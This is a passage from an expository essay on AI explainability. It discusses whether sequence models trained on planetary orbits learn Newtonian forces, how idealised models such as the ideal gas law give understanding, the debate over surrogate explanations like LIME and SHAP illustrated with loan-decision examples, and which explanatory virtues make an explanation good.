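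The Othello results also raise a doubt about the probe. A transformer that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training did not improve these scores. But when the researchers taught both transformers to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one only 75 percent. The trained network must have learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Across the models they tested, however, better probe scores tended to go with better performance on new tasks.

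Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the coordinates from five solar systems and the force at 10 of 450 points, then asked it to predict the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

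*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to how Vafa and colleagues designed it. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so before training the network had no information about which bins were next to each other. Training taught it this only roughly. Liu and colleagues could read a bin's coordinate from the trained network's internal representation of that bin with an R² of 0.86. They argue that without a good map of space, the network could not work out distances, let alone forces. This may be too strong, because the same network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. It may have stored the map in a form that their method couldn't read, as they acknowledge.

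Using raw coordinates avoids the problem but lets small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in to predict further ahead. The planet's predicted path may then fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks using raw coordinates predicted better than the best ones using bins.

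The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use at each step. Liu and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for the force on the planet and for the shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit. They used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of that activity.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long-range prediction error |
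|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Giving a network only two positions pushes it towards calculating forces. Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would carry on in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it towards the sun by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate this shift, whereas one given 100 can work out the ellipse and continue along it.

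The network with the longer context predicted better because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing between the two networks by long-range accuracy would therefore have favored the one that represented forces less precisely. In the wheat example, scarce data meant that a false model could predict better than the true one. Here the better predictor was less mechanistic but still true, since a single planet's orbit really is an ellipse.

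It can still be useful for explanation. Kepler's laws explain why a planet returns to the same place and why it moves faster when it is closer to the sun. They help much less if something disturbs the orbit, such as a brief tug from a passing star. The positions recorded before the tug then lie on the wrong ellipse, but Newton's laws can still give the next position from two recorded after it. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will work better in unfamiliar situations like this.

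Their force-based network also does not learn all of Newton's law of gravity. All the orbits in their dataset go around the same sun. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly a sun pulls, so a network given only two can learn how gravity varies with distance but not how it depends on mass. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' simulations had different masses, which made the task harder.

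A more general weakness of linear probes is that they show that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Force and the shape of the ellipse are closely related, so a network that calculates one may also contain a readable trace of the other. To find out which one a network uses, researchers could alter the internal activity that represents force and see whether the predicted positions change as Newton's laws require.

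### Who supplied the law?

Both orbit studies depended on researchers who already knew Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues had to specify it before they could test for it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that, under Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the current and previous ones. A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon would not know to prefer two positions to 100, and the prediction errors would give her reason to choose 100.

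Oh and Jin anticipate the objection that researchers can build the right causal structure into a model, so that a faithful explanation of the model also describes the world. They reply that the structure then comes from the researchers' assumptions, not from the model's reliability or the explanation's faithfulness. Such assumptions also determine only part of the structure. For example, limiting a network to two positions makes it use a local rule but leaves open how it calculates the force.

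The reply is correct, but it understates how much a scientist can learn by starting from a general assumption. Many physical processes depend only on their recent state, so she could reasonably limit a network's context without knowing anything about gravity. She could then learn from the network how gravity weakens with distance. She would still need outside evidence that the assumption held for planets, but she wouldn't need to know the law in advance.

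The orbit studies also don't set a limit on what AI systems can discover, because they mostly tested small networks trained for a single task on fixed records. Oh and Jin's argument applies to predictive models of any size, but only when researchers rely solely on the model's accuracy and a faithful explanation of the model. An AI system that draws on existing physics and runs its own experiments can collect the outside evidence that their argument requires.

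## How an inaccurate model can give understanding

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. If a false model of a gas can help people understand gases, a surrogate model that differs from a neural network might help them understand the network. Philosophers disagree about whether the falsehoods in surrogates are as harmless as those in the gas model.

### A law that no gas obeys

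The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount *n* and temperature *T*:

PV = nRT

Here R is a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that gas molecules take up almost no room and never attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas.

How much this matters depends on how crowded the molecules are. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for the molecules' size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the two equations give these pressures:

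| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

At 25 litres, the molecules are so far apart that their attraction hardly affects the pressure. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that a physicist could learn this from a more accurate equation, by checking that the correction terms shrink to almost zero. The ideal gas law makes it obvious by leaving those terms out. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood that people keep because it helps them understand something.

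### Skill, purpose and causal patterns

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as tiny bouncing balls can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster balls hit the walls harder and more often. Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI* that de Regt thinks standards of intelligibility change. In the 17th century, physicists found forces intelligible only if they acted by contact. After Newton's success, physicists came to regard gravity acting at a distance as a standard of intelligibility.

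Catherine Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that a model only has to be "true enough". In a passage that Páez quotes, she says a model can qualify by being approximately true, by being wrong only in ways that don't matter, or by failing only in cases nobody cares about. The ideal gas law is true enough for someone filling a party balloon, but not for someone designing a fire extinguisher that holds carbon dioxide under high pressure.

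Angela Potochnik emphasises causal patterns, which are rough regularities in how changing one thing affects another. Many such patterns operate at once, and an idealisation can hide some of them to make another easier to see. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with bats that failed to feed that night. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two bats, in which each does better in the long run by helping a partner that helps it. The model assumes infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually. Sexual reproduction and chance affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the benefits of sharing harder to see.

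Michael Strevens is stricter, allowing modellers to distort only factors that make no difference to what they are explaining. The ideal gas law meets this standard when the gas is thin enough, but the bat model meets it less easily.

### Must understanding be true?

Factivists hold that people understand something only if what they believe about it is true. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who thinks vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand the fire. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be strange to say she therefore can't understand the collapse.

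The homeowner is wrong about what caused the fire. The engineer relies on a false theory, but she may be right that a corroded bolt gave way, and a more accurate theory would barely change her calculations. If the bolt had actually held, she would understand the collapse no better than the homeowner understands the fire. Páez's example shows that an explanation can rely on a false theory, but not that its main claim can be false.

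Moderate factivists can accept the bridge example because they require only the central claims to be true. One of them, Jonathan Kvanvig, says idealised models give understanding only "in an honorific sense". But a factivist can still agree that the ideal gas law helps people see something true, namely that molecular attraction hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas.

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski apply the truth requirement to what people infer. They hold that understanding something means being able to say correctly what would happen if it were different. Páez objects that nobody can verify many of these claims, and that no scientific theory is ever absolutely confirmed. This makes it hard to be certain that someone understands, but false inferences still don't count as understanding. The objection is also weaker for an opaque model than for the climate or the economy, because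 an analyst can change an input and run the model again. When understanding is judged by what people infer, a surrogate's false assumptions matter only if they lead its users to wrong conclusions about what they want to know.

### Páez's case for aiming at understanding

Páez argues that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models and try to make them understandable instead. His argument runs as follows:

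1. An explanation must be true. Otherwise, Ptolemy's astronomy would explain how the planets move.
2. Surrogates are false of the models they describe. Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, so nobody would need the original.
3. Surrogates therefore don't explain opaque models.
4. People can understand something by means of a model that is partly false.
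5. Explainable AI should therefore aim at understanding, and people should judge a surrogate by whether it helps its users understand the opaque model.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher reject the third claim, arguing that complexity doesn't make a thing unexplainable. To explain why a network labelled a picture as it did, they would list the network's weights and the picture's pixel values and deduce the label. Páez replies that nobody can check the weights in the hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would predict equally well. That is true for an outsider who sees only the outputs, but a developer has the weights in a file. However, the list would be too long for anyone to follow.

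A completely accurate explanation of a complex model is as opaque as the model, while a simplified one is partly false. Oh (2024) describes this dilemma in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, and Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz also discuss it.

Researchers can avoid this dilemma by giving true explanations of particular facts about a network, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. In the earlier example of a network that used only postcodes, the statement "changing this applicant's income would not change her prediction" was simple and true. Páez's argument is stronger against surrogates meant to summarise a whole complex model in a few rules.

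### Toy surrogates

Páez holds that people show they understand a model by using it successfully, for example by predicting its outputs, working out how to change them, fixing the model or gaming it. He is mainly interested in objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole system and how its parts depend on each other. Oh and Jin note that this kind of understanding comes in degrees, doesn't require an explanation and may involve connections that are only probabilistic. It is therefore easier to achieve than understanding why something happened.

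A toy model is an extremely simple, highly idealised model, like Schelling's checkerboard. Páez uses the term "toy surrogate" for a surrogate simple enough for people without technical training to use, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. He thinks this simplicity can be worth some loss of accuracy, but the surrogate must still approximate the opaque model's performance "to a reasonable degree", and user studies must show that people can interpret it. He gives no figure for a reasonable degree because different users need different things.

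One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2017 from a random forest. The forest used patients' prescriptions, demographics and diagnosis codes to classify them as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. The tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list.

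Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their habits, because it shows that lower cholesterol and less tobacco affect the forest's classification. But the tree only describes how the forest classifies patients, so doctors would need other evidence to tell a patient how giving up tobacco would change her risk of diabetes.

Toy surrogates don't fit neatly into the usual types of idealisation. Physicists introduce Galilean idealisations to make a problem solvable and hope to remove them later, but removing all the simplifications from a toy surrogate would turn it back into the opaque model. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that really make a difference. Páez argues that toy surrogates don't fit this type either, because many different surrogates can be equally accurate and there is no "ground truth" to choose between them.

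The second argument is weaker. When the target is a network, which inputs it relies on is a matter of fact. A good match may not reveal those inputs, but changing an input and running the network again can show whether the network relies on it, as it did with the postcode network.

Páez prefers toy surrogates, such as decision trees, to methods that alter one case at a time, because a tree shows a general structure from which people can work out many what-if answers. A single altered case doesn't justify a general rule, but the answer it gives is true of the opaque model. An answer worked out from a tree may not be, so a user who has both methods should check the tree's answers against the model.

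### Explanation or rationalisation?

People sometimes act for one reason and later make up a better-sounding one. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that surrogates similarly provide rationalisations, which leave people with "ersatz understanding". The objection can be put like this:

1. A surrogate works differently from the opaque model.
2. It also matches the model's outputs imperfectly.
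3. If a surrogate does both, it probably doesn't give people much understanding of the model.
4. Surrogates therefore don't give people much understanding of opaque models.

In 2022, the philosopher Will Fleisher accepted the first two claims but rejected the third. The ideal gas law also misrepresents how its target works and predicts imperfectly, but people learn from it. Fleisher argued that surrogates are idealised models of other models and can have the same three benefits as idealised models in science:

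- **Simplicity.** People can follow a short formula but not a large network.
- **Flagging.** The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, which signals that it hardly matters. When LIME greys out part of a photograph, it similarly signals that this part hardly affected the classification.
- **Focus.** The bat model leaves out real influences to show the effect of sharing. A local surrogate leaves out the effects of large changes to a case to show the effects of small ones.

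This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can't in principle give understanding. It doesn't show that any particular surrogate succeeds, and Fleisher acknowledges that current methods often disagree. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that these methods aim at a recognised kind of idealisation.

The surrogate that used income to imitate the postcode network had all three benefits. It was a one-line formula, it left out postcodes as if they didn't matter, and it focused on how the network's predictions varied with income. Yet it was wrong about what the network used. Physicists can ignore molecular attraction in a thin gas because they can show that it makes little difference there. The analyst left out postcodes only to keep the formula readable, without evidence that they didn't matter.

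Oh defends surrogate models by comparing them with human experts, who often make good decisions but give reasons that don't match how they made them. Oh cites studies by Bilalić and colleagues in which what experts paid attention to often didn't match the reasoning they reported. If we still trust the experts, Oh argues, we could also accept surrogates that reliably produce knowledge. But the experts' record is a reason to trust their decisions, not their accounts of how they made them, and a surrogate is like the account.

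Another response is to claim less for surrogates. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only for theories that fit everything observable. It proposes that a surrogate should reproduce every output of the opaque model observed so far, without claiming to show the model's true reasoning. This is a stricter test of fit than researchers usually apply, and it avoids the charge of rationalisation. But a table of past inputs and outputs would also pass the test, without explaining to an applicant why the network refused her.

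### When a distortion misleads

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that being false doesn't make a surrogate useless, but she wants a way to distinguish good idealisations from deceptive ones. Her example of a deceptive one comes from a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. Modellers later removed the 5 km limit because it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

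Suppose a nature reserve receives six units of nitrogen from a farm and four from a motorway 8 km away. With the distance limit, the model would leave out the motorway and attribute 100 percent of the nitrogen to the farm instead of 60 percent. The same limit might be harmless in a study of land right beside a motorway.

Sullivan proposes four conditions for an acceptable distortion:

1. **Purpose.** The explanation must have a purpose that suits the situation. Helping someone understand a decision is a different purpose from helping her reverse it.
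2. **Practice.** There must be a good justification for this way of idealising, and it must suit the purpose.
3. **Ideals and rules.** The practice has certain ideals, such as simplicity. Researchers must turn these into a rule they can test, and the explanation must pass the test.
4. **Presentation.** What users see must fit the purpose, and they must know the explanation's limits.

She applies these conditions to LIME and SHAP on the assumption that they follow Strevens's practice of distorting only what makes no difference. She considers three possible rules, where *b* is the opaque model and *e* is the model that explains it:

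- **Map.** The two models give the same output for every input: b(x) = e(x).
- **Elimination.** Removing any of the inputs that *e* treats as irrelevant, alone or together, leaves the opaque model's decision unchanged: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the inputs and Y is the ones removed.
- **Prob.** Another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail the map test. In one comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85 percent of the time. She knows of no experiment that directly checks the elimination test, but she doubts that LIME and SHAP reliably pass it, because researchers have built models designed to make their explanations hide the most important input.

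Map is too strict. The ideal gas law would fail it because its predictions are never exactly right for a real gas. A fairer rule would specify how large an error is acceptable and for which cases.

Elimination catches errors that a looser version of map would miss. Suppose the bank with the postcode network lends whenever the predicted chance of repayment is at least 80 percent. If incomes and postcode scores follow bell curves, the income surrogate gives the same decision as the network for more than 95 percent of applicants. But the surrogate treats postcodes as irrelevant, even though moving an applicant to a different postcode can change the network's decision. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may need to pass both map and elimination. Testing every way of removing ten supposedly irrelevant inputs would mean checking 1,023 combinations.

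### Testing a local linear surrogate

Suppose another bank also requires a predicted repayment chance of at least 80 percent. An applicant has debts equal to 40 percent of her yearly income and savings of £2,000, and the bank's network predicts a 70 percent chance that she will repay. Each percentage point of debt lowers the prediction by half a point. Savings up to £5,000 make no difference, but each £1,000 above that adds 2.5 points.

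An analyst queries the network on copies of her file with slightly different debts and with savings between £1,000 and £3,000. The best linear surrogate is

predicted chance of repayment = 70 − 0.5 × (debt − 40)

The surrogate gives savings a weight of zero. Whether this distortion is acceptable depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she asks why someone with the same savings but debts of 36 percent of income got 72 percent, the surrogate correctly identifies the difference in debt as the reason. If she asks how to get the loan, it misleads her by implying that she has to halve her debts to 20 percent of her income, when she could also qualify by increasing her savings to £9,000.

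The surrogate passes map on all the copies, where it matches the network exactly. With savings of £9,000, it fails by 10 points. Whether it passes elimination depends on how the analyst "removes" her savings. If the analyst sets them to zero, the prediction stays at 70 percent and the bank still refuses her. Replacing them with the average for all applicants, say £10,000, raises the prediction to 82.5 percent, and she gets the loan.

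The bank's wording matters just as much, because it can determine whether the applicant learns something or is misled. The bank could use the same surrogate to support "your savings make no difference", which is false, or "a small change in your savings would make no difference", which is true.

Good advice also depends on facts outside the network. If someone took a second job to save more, other parts of their file might change too. Sullivan therefore argues that advice on reversing a decision needs a model of how a person's circumstances affect each other. An explanation that treats each input as independent may be fine for understanding the network but give unrealistic advice.

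Sullivan suggests using several surrogates when one fails, as chemists do with incompatible models of chemical bonds. For example, a local surrogate could explain the effect of small changes to the input, and another method could look for larger changes that would reverse the decision. But someone has to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may suit engineers checking a model better than people affected by the model's decisions.

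### Detecting a false sense of understanding

Páez admits that surrogates can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". A person with false understanding feels that she understands, so her own report won't reveal the problem. It might show up if we ask her to predict what the opaque model will do in new cases.

Páez describes two experiments that tested whether explanations help people predict a system's output. Alqaraawi and colleagues gave people saliency maps for an image classifier and found that the maps did very little to help them predict its output for new images. Van der Waa and colleagues tested how well people understood a system that gave advice. Telling them what would have changed the advice was no better than giving no explanation. Showing them rules helped them identify the factor that had decided the advice, but not predict the advice in new situations. Someone tested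 only on identifying that factor could come away too confident.

Such tests are less common than they should be. In a survey by Keane and colleagues that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies.

Researchers must score people's answers against the opaque model, because scoring them against the surrogate shows only whether people can read the surrogate. The choice of cases matters too. A person who had learned the income surrogate would do well on past applicants and seem to understand the postcode network, but she would answer wrongly if asked about a change in income alone.

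Successful use is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the uses cover the changes people want to know about. Otherwise, Páez's criterion again comes close to measuring fidelity, except that a person, rather than the surrogate, makes the predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, offers a way to make this precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate for answering a chosen set of causal questions about a model. The explanation's risk is its average error over those questions:

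risk(e) = average of D(the model's answer, the surrogate's answer)

Here D is the distance between the two answers. For the applicant with £2,000 in savings, the local surrogate's risk is zero if all the questions are about small changes. A question about savings of £9,000 adds an error of 10 points. The paper also considers whether the questions could, in principle, distinguish between rival surrogates. Questions about small changes couldn't distinguish the bank's surrogate from one that correctly included the effect of savings above £5,000.

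People also need to know where an explanation stops being reliable. Oh calls this approach "bounded factivity", meaning truth within explicit limits, and recommends testing those limits empirically. A user study could include questions the surrogate can't answer and let people say so. An applicant who had seen only the local surrogate should say she doesn't know whether £7,000 more in savings would help. If she confidently says it wouldn't, the surrogate has given her a false sense of understanding.

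People's confidence that they understand has to be tested separately, because people tend to see what they expect. Ghassemi and colleagues observe that the brightest part of a heat map on an X-ray can contain both useful and useless information, so a doctor can assume that the network noticed what she would have noticed. Researchers could give some doctors a heat map from a different network without telling them. If those doctors were as confident as the others that they understood the diagnosis, their confidence would not be evidence that they did.

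## Which virtues make an explanation good

An explanatory virtue is a property, such as simplicity or scope, that makes one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a complete list of a network's calculations the "straightforward explanation" of that network. Such a list is accurate, precise and causal, but it isn't simple and it predicts nothing new. If good explanations need virtues that accurate predictors can do without, modellers have a reason to build models for explanation differently from models for prediction.

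### Which virtues prediction needs

*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) lists 22 virtues drawn from philosophy and psychology, in five groups. The groups concern how well an explanation fits the evidence, how coherent it is, how much it covers, how brief it is and how it fares over time. Writers sometimes use the same word for different virtues. For example, one author calls an explanation deep if it doesn't raise more questions than it answers, while others call it deep if it answers many questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

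To compare explaining with predicting, it helps to sort the main virtues by whether a predictive model needs them:

| Virtue | Meaning | Does a predictive model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the known cases | Yes |
| Success on new data | Fits cases nobody used to build it | Yes |
| Simplicity | Uses few or short assumptions | Only if it improves accuracy |
| Causal depth | Gives the results of many possible changes | No |
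| Unification | Accounts for different facts together | No |
| Relevance | Answers the question someone asked | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call success on new data "fruitfulness" and compare it to a model's score on test data. Their standard for explanations is higher than the usual one for predictors, because an explanation gets top marks only if it predicts new phenomena, even on test cases chosen to try to break it. The forecaster who relied on the barometer would pass an ordinary test but fail this one if someone held the needle down.

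Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony (how few things an explanation refers to), conciseness (how short its description is) and complexity (the length of the shortest program that could generate it). An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. The explanation of the network that used only postcodes was very parsimonious, since only one input mattered, but it was not concise, because a full description would need a score for each of several thousand postcodes.

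Predictive modellers like simple models because a model with too many parameters can fit the noise in its training data. If a larger model does better on new cases, they have no reason to keep the smaller one. But Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, point out that simple explanations are also easier for people to remember, use and teach. These advantages remain even when data are plentiful.

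Woodward also treats simplicity as a means to something else. We tend to justify preferring a simple hypothesis by saying that it is easier to test or calculate with. So simplicity may be only a means in explanation as well as in prediction, but in explanation it helps people work within their limits, while in prediction it improves statistical accuracy. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, draws a related distinction between how an explanation relates to reality and how it relates to the people who use it.

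### Explanatory depth

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock used the interventionist account to argue that one explanation is deeper than another if it correctly answers all the same what-if questions and some more. If a disease depends on both exposure to a germ and the state of the patient's immune system, an explanation that covers both is deeper than one that mentions only the germ.

For the applicant with £2,000 in savings, a rule that also covered savings above £5,000 would be deeper than her local surrogate. She could use it to answer the same questions correctly and also to find out how much she had to save to get the loan.

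A single what-if answer gives very little depth. Suppose a bank tells a woman who earns £24,000 that it would have lent to her if she earned £30,000. She can't tell what would have happened at £27,000. She will probably assume that earning more always helps, which may not be true of the network. A rule that relates income to the decision would cover all these cases.

Depth also depends on how abstractly an explanation describes the cause. In a well-known philosophical example, a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red and then shows it a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one, whereas saying that it pecked because the card was red correctly implies that it would have pecked at both.

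A good description of a cause is as abstract as it can be without bringing in things that played no part. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin, "it pecked because something stimulated it" covers even more cases. But it is a worse explanation of why the pigeon pecked at the card, because it brings in tickling, and nobody tickled the pigeon's chin.

Generality matters in explanations of image classifiers, whose inputs are individual pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) found a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but classified the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A list of the yellow pixels would describe only that photograph, whereas "the classifier tends to call mostly yellow pictures bananas", if true, would also help predict how it labels other photographs.

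One explanation can cover several models. Some classifiers recognised the tench, a fish, by the fingers holding it, because the training photographs usually showed someone posing with their catch. The networks that detected COVID-19 from the markers on X-rays had the same problem. In both cases, an irrelevant feature was correlated with the right answer in the training data, so relying on it was an easy way to be accurate. This explanation lacks detail, but unlike a surrogate for one trained network, it can be used to predict what would happen if the training data were different. For example, adding photographs of tench without hands should make a classifier rely less on fingers.

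Covering more cases doesn't improve an explanation if it is wrong about those cases. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" applies to more people than "high LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol causes heart disease". But if only LDL cholesterol is harmful, the broader claim is false of people whose cholesterol is high only because they have a lot of the other kind.

An explanation can also be better because it holds under a wider range of background conditions, distinguishes the outcome from closer alternatives, connects with other things people know, or is easier to reason with. Each of these virtues helps people answer more what-if questions or answer them more easily, so they are more than matters of taste.

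An explanation's relevance depends on what someone is asking. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. SHAP compares a loan applicant's score with the average score in a baseline group, but the applicant may want to know why the bank refused her and lent to her colleague. If the colleague's score is also far from the average, SHAP's values may not directly explain why the two were treated differently. A predictive model can be perfectly accurate without answering either question.

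### Explaining facts together

Newton's laws are impressive partly because they explain falling apples, tides and planetary orbits together. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes the unificationist account of explanation, which Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 and Philip Kitcher later refined. On this account, explaining something means showing that it belongs to a pattern that also covers seemingly unrelated things.

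Wojtowicz and DeDeo express part of this idea mathematically, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it to explanations of neural networks. Let *x* be a set of observations, *xᵢ* one of them and *E* an explanation. Then

log p(x | E) = Σ log p(xᵢ | E) + log [ p(x | E) / Π p(xᵢ | E) ]

The left-hand side is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the explanation gives to all the observations together. The first term on the right is descriptiveness, which measures how well the explanation accounts for each observation separately. The second is co-explanation, which measures how much better it accounts for the observations together than separately.

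Suppose a bank's network refuses half of all applicants, and an analyst sees it refuse both members of a married couple who applied separately. She considers two hypotheses. One is that the network always makes the same decision about both members of a couple, because it relies on their shared postcode. The other is that its decisions about them are independent.

| | Same decision | Independent decisions |
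|---|---|---|
| Probability of each refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Descriptiveness | log 1/4 | log 1/4 |
| Probability of both refusals | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Co-explanation | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |

The hypotheses explain each refusal equally well, but the postcode hypothesis gains log 2 by linking the refusals. If ten couples all got matching decisions, its lead would be 10 log 2, so the results would be 1,024 times as probable under it as under the other hypothesis. A single couple with different decisions would refute the postcode hypothesis.

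Unification is the average co-explanation to expect if an explanation is true, so the analyst can calculate it before she sees any decisions. In this example, it is log 2 for the postcode hypothesis and zero for its rival.

Whether prediction rewards unification depends on whether predictions are scored separately or jointly. The analyst would be right half the time with either hypothesis if she predicted each applicant's decision separately. If she had to predict the decisions about both members of a couple together, the postcode hypothesis would do better. Accuracy and fidelity scores generally average over individual cases, so they don't reflect this advantage.

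Unification can also go too far. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation. Their theories connect many odd facts, but only by supposing an elaborate web of hidden events. Woodward says that social scientists disagree about how much unification matters. Many economists praise rational choice theory for providing one framework for all social science, while many sociologists don't consider unification an important aim.

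### A score for being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take another virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ptolemy's followers could rescue his astronomy from an awkward observation by adding another small circle to a planet's path. If people can adjust an explanation that easily, its fit to the evidence says little in its favour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the score

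hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability the explanation gives to the data, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

Statisticians use almost the same formula to choose predictive models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 log L, where *k* is the number of parameters a model estimates and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. Dividing by −2 gives log L − k, so if complexity means the number of parameters, ranking models by hv is the same as ranking them by AIC.

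The wheat example shows what the score favours. Adding phosphorus to the nitrogen-only model costs one point, for one extra parameter. If the modeller knows that the noise variance is 4, the addition raises the log-likelihood by an average of

(4 + S) / (2 × 4)

where S is the signal that only phosphorus carries. The 4 in the numerator is there because even a useless variable would fit some of the noise. With 50 fields, S is 0.86 and the average gain is 0.61, which is less than the cost, so the score tends to favour the false model. With 1,000 fields, the gain is 2.6 and the score favours the true one. The gain equals the cost at about 234 fields, the same point at which the true model starts to predict better.

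In this case, the score identifies the better predictor, which may not be the better explanation. It also can't separate the two barometer forecasters, because their rules fit the undisturbed records equally well and are about equally long. Other measures of complexity would change the numbers, but the score would still depend only on fit and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't rely on the score alone; they also require explanations to be causal.

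### Does an explanation need a mechanism?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts to find out how they produce its outputs. They say an explanation in this field is valid only if it is testable, concerns the network itself, refers to real things inside it and traces a continuous causal chain to the output. By this standard, an explanation of why a hot rod gets longer must give the mechanism, such as "its atoms vibrate more and move further apart", rather than just the general rule that metals expand when heated.

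Zukerman seems to take the opposite view. Her catalogue of virtues includes causal adequacy, meaning that the causes a theory cites could plausibly produce what it is meant to explain. She considers it irrelevant to explaining a model's output because explanations don't cause models or their outputs.

This reason isn't convincing. An explanation of a house fire doesn't cause the fire, but the faulty wiring it mentions does. Similarly, an applicant's postcode can cause a network to give her a low score. Zukerman also wants explanations of models to handle what-if questions, and on Woodward's account, answering those correctly is most of a causal explanation's job. Zukerman's disagreement with Ayonrinde and Jaburi is less about whether causes matter than about whether an explanation has to trace them through the network.

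What makes an explanation good depends on who needs it. An applicant who learns that a network scored her by her postcode alone knows which changes to her file would matter, and she doesn't need to know which parts of the network did the calculation. An engineer who wants to stop the network from using postcodes may need to know which parts those are. Two networks could give every applicant the same score by different internal steps, so the applicant's explanation would be true of both, but the engineer's would be true of only one.

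Finding the right mechanism is difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two studies of how networks solve the same mathematical task (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023; Stander and colleagues, 2024). The two studies' explanations both appeared valid but described incompatible mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a method called compact proofs for choosing between such explanations. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. An explanation is better if it leads to a higher guaranteed accuracy, or to a proof that takes less computation to check. Running the network on every possible input would give the best guarantee but take an enormous amount of computation, so a shorter proof is evidence that the researchers have found some real structure. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

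### Are virtues signs of truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as reliable signs that an explanation is true. Woodward argues that this confuses how good an explanation would be if it were true with the evidence that it is true. Predicting schizophrenia from a few genes would be very useful, but that is no reason to think anyone can do it, and very many genes each have a small effect. He thinks it is just as mistaken to infer that an explanation is true because it would explain a lot.

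In one of his examples, doctors had strong evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before they knew how. A detailed account of its mechanism would have been a better explanation if true, but the fact that aspirin worked was not evidence for any particular mechanism. A more detailed claim is also less likely to be true than the less detailed claim it implies, because it can be wrong in more ways.

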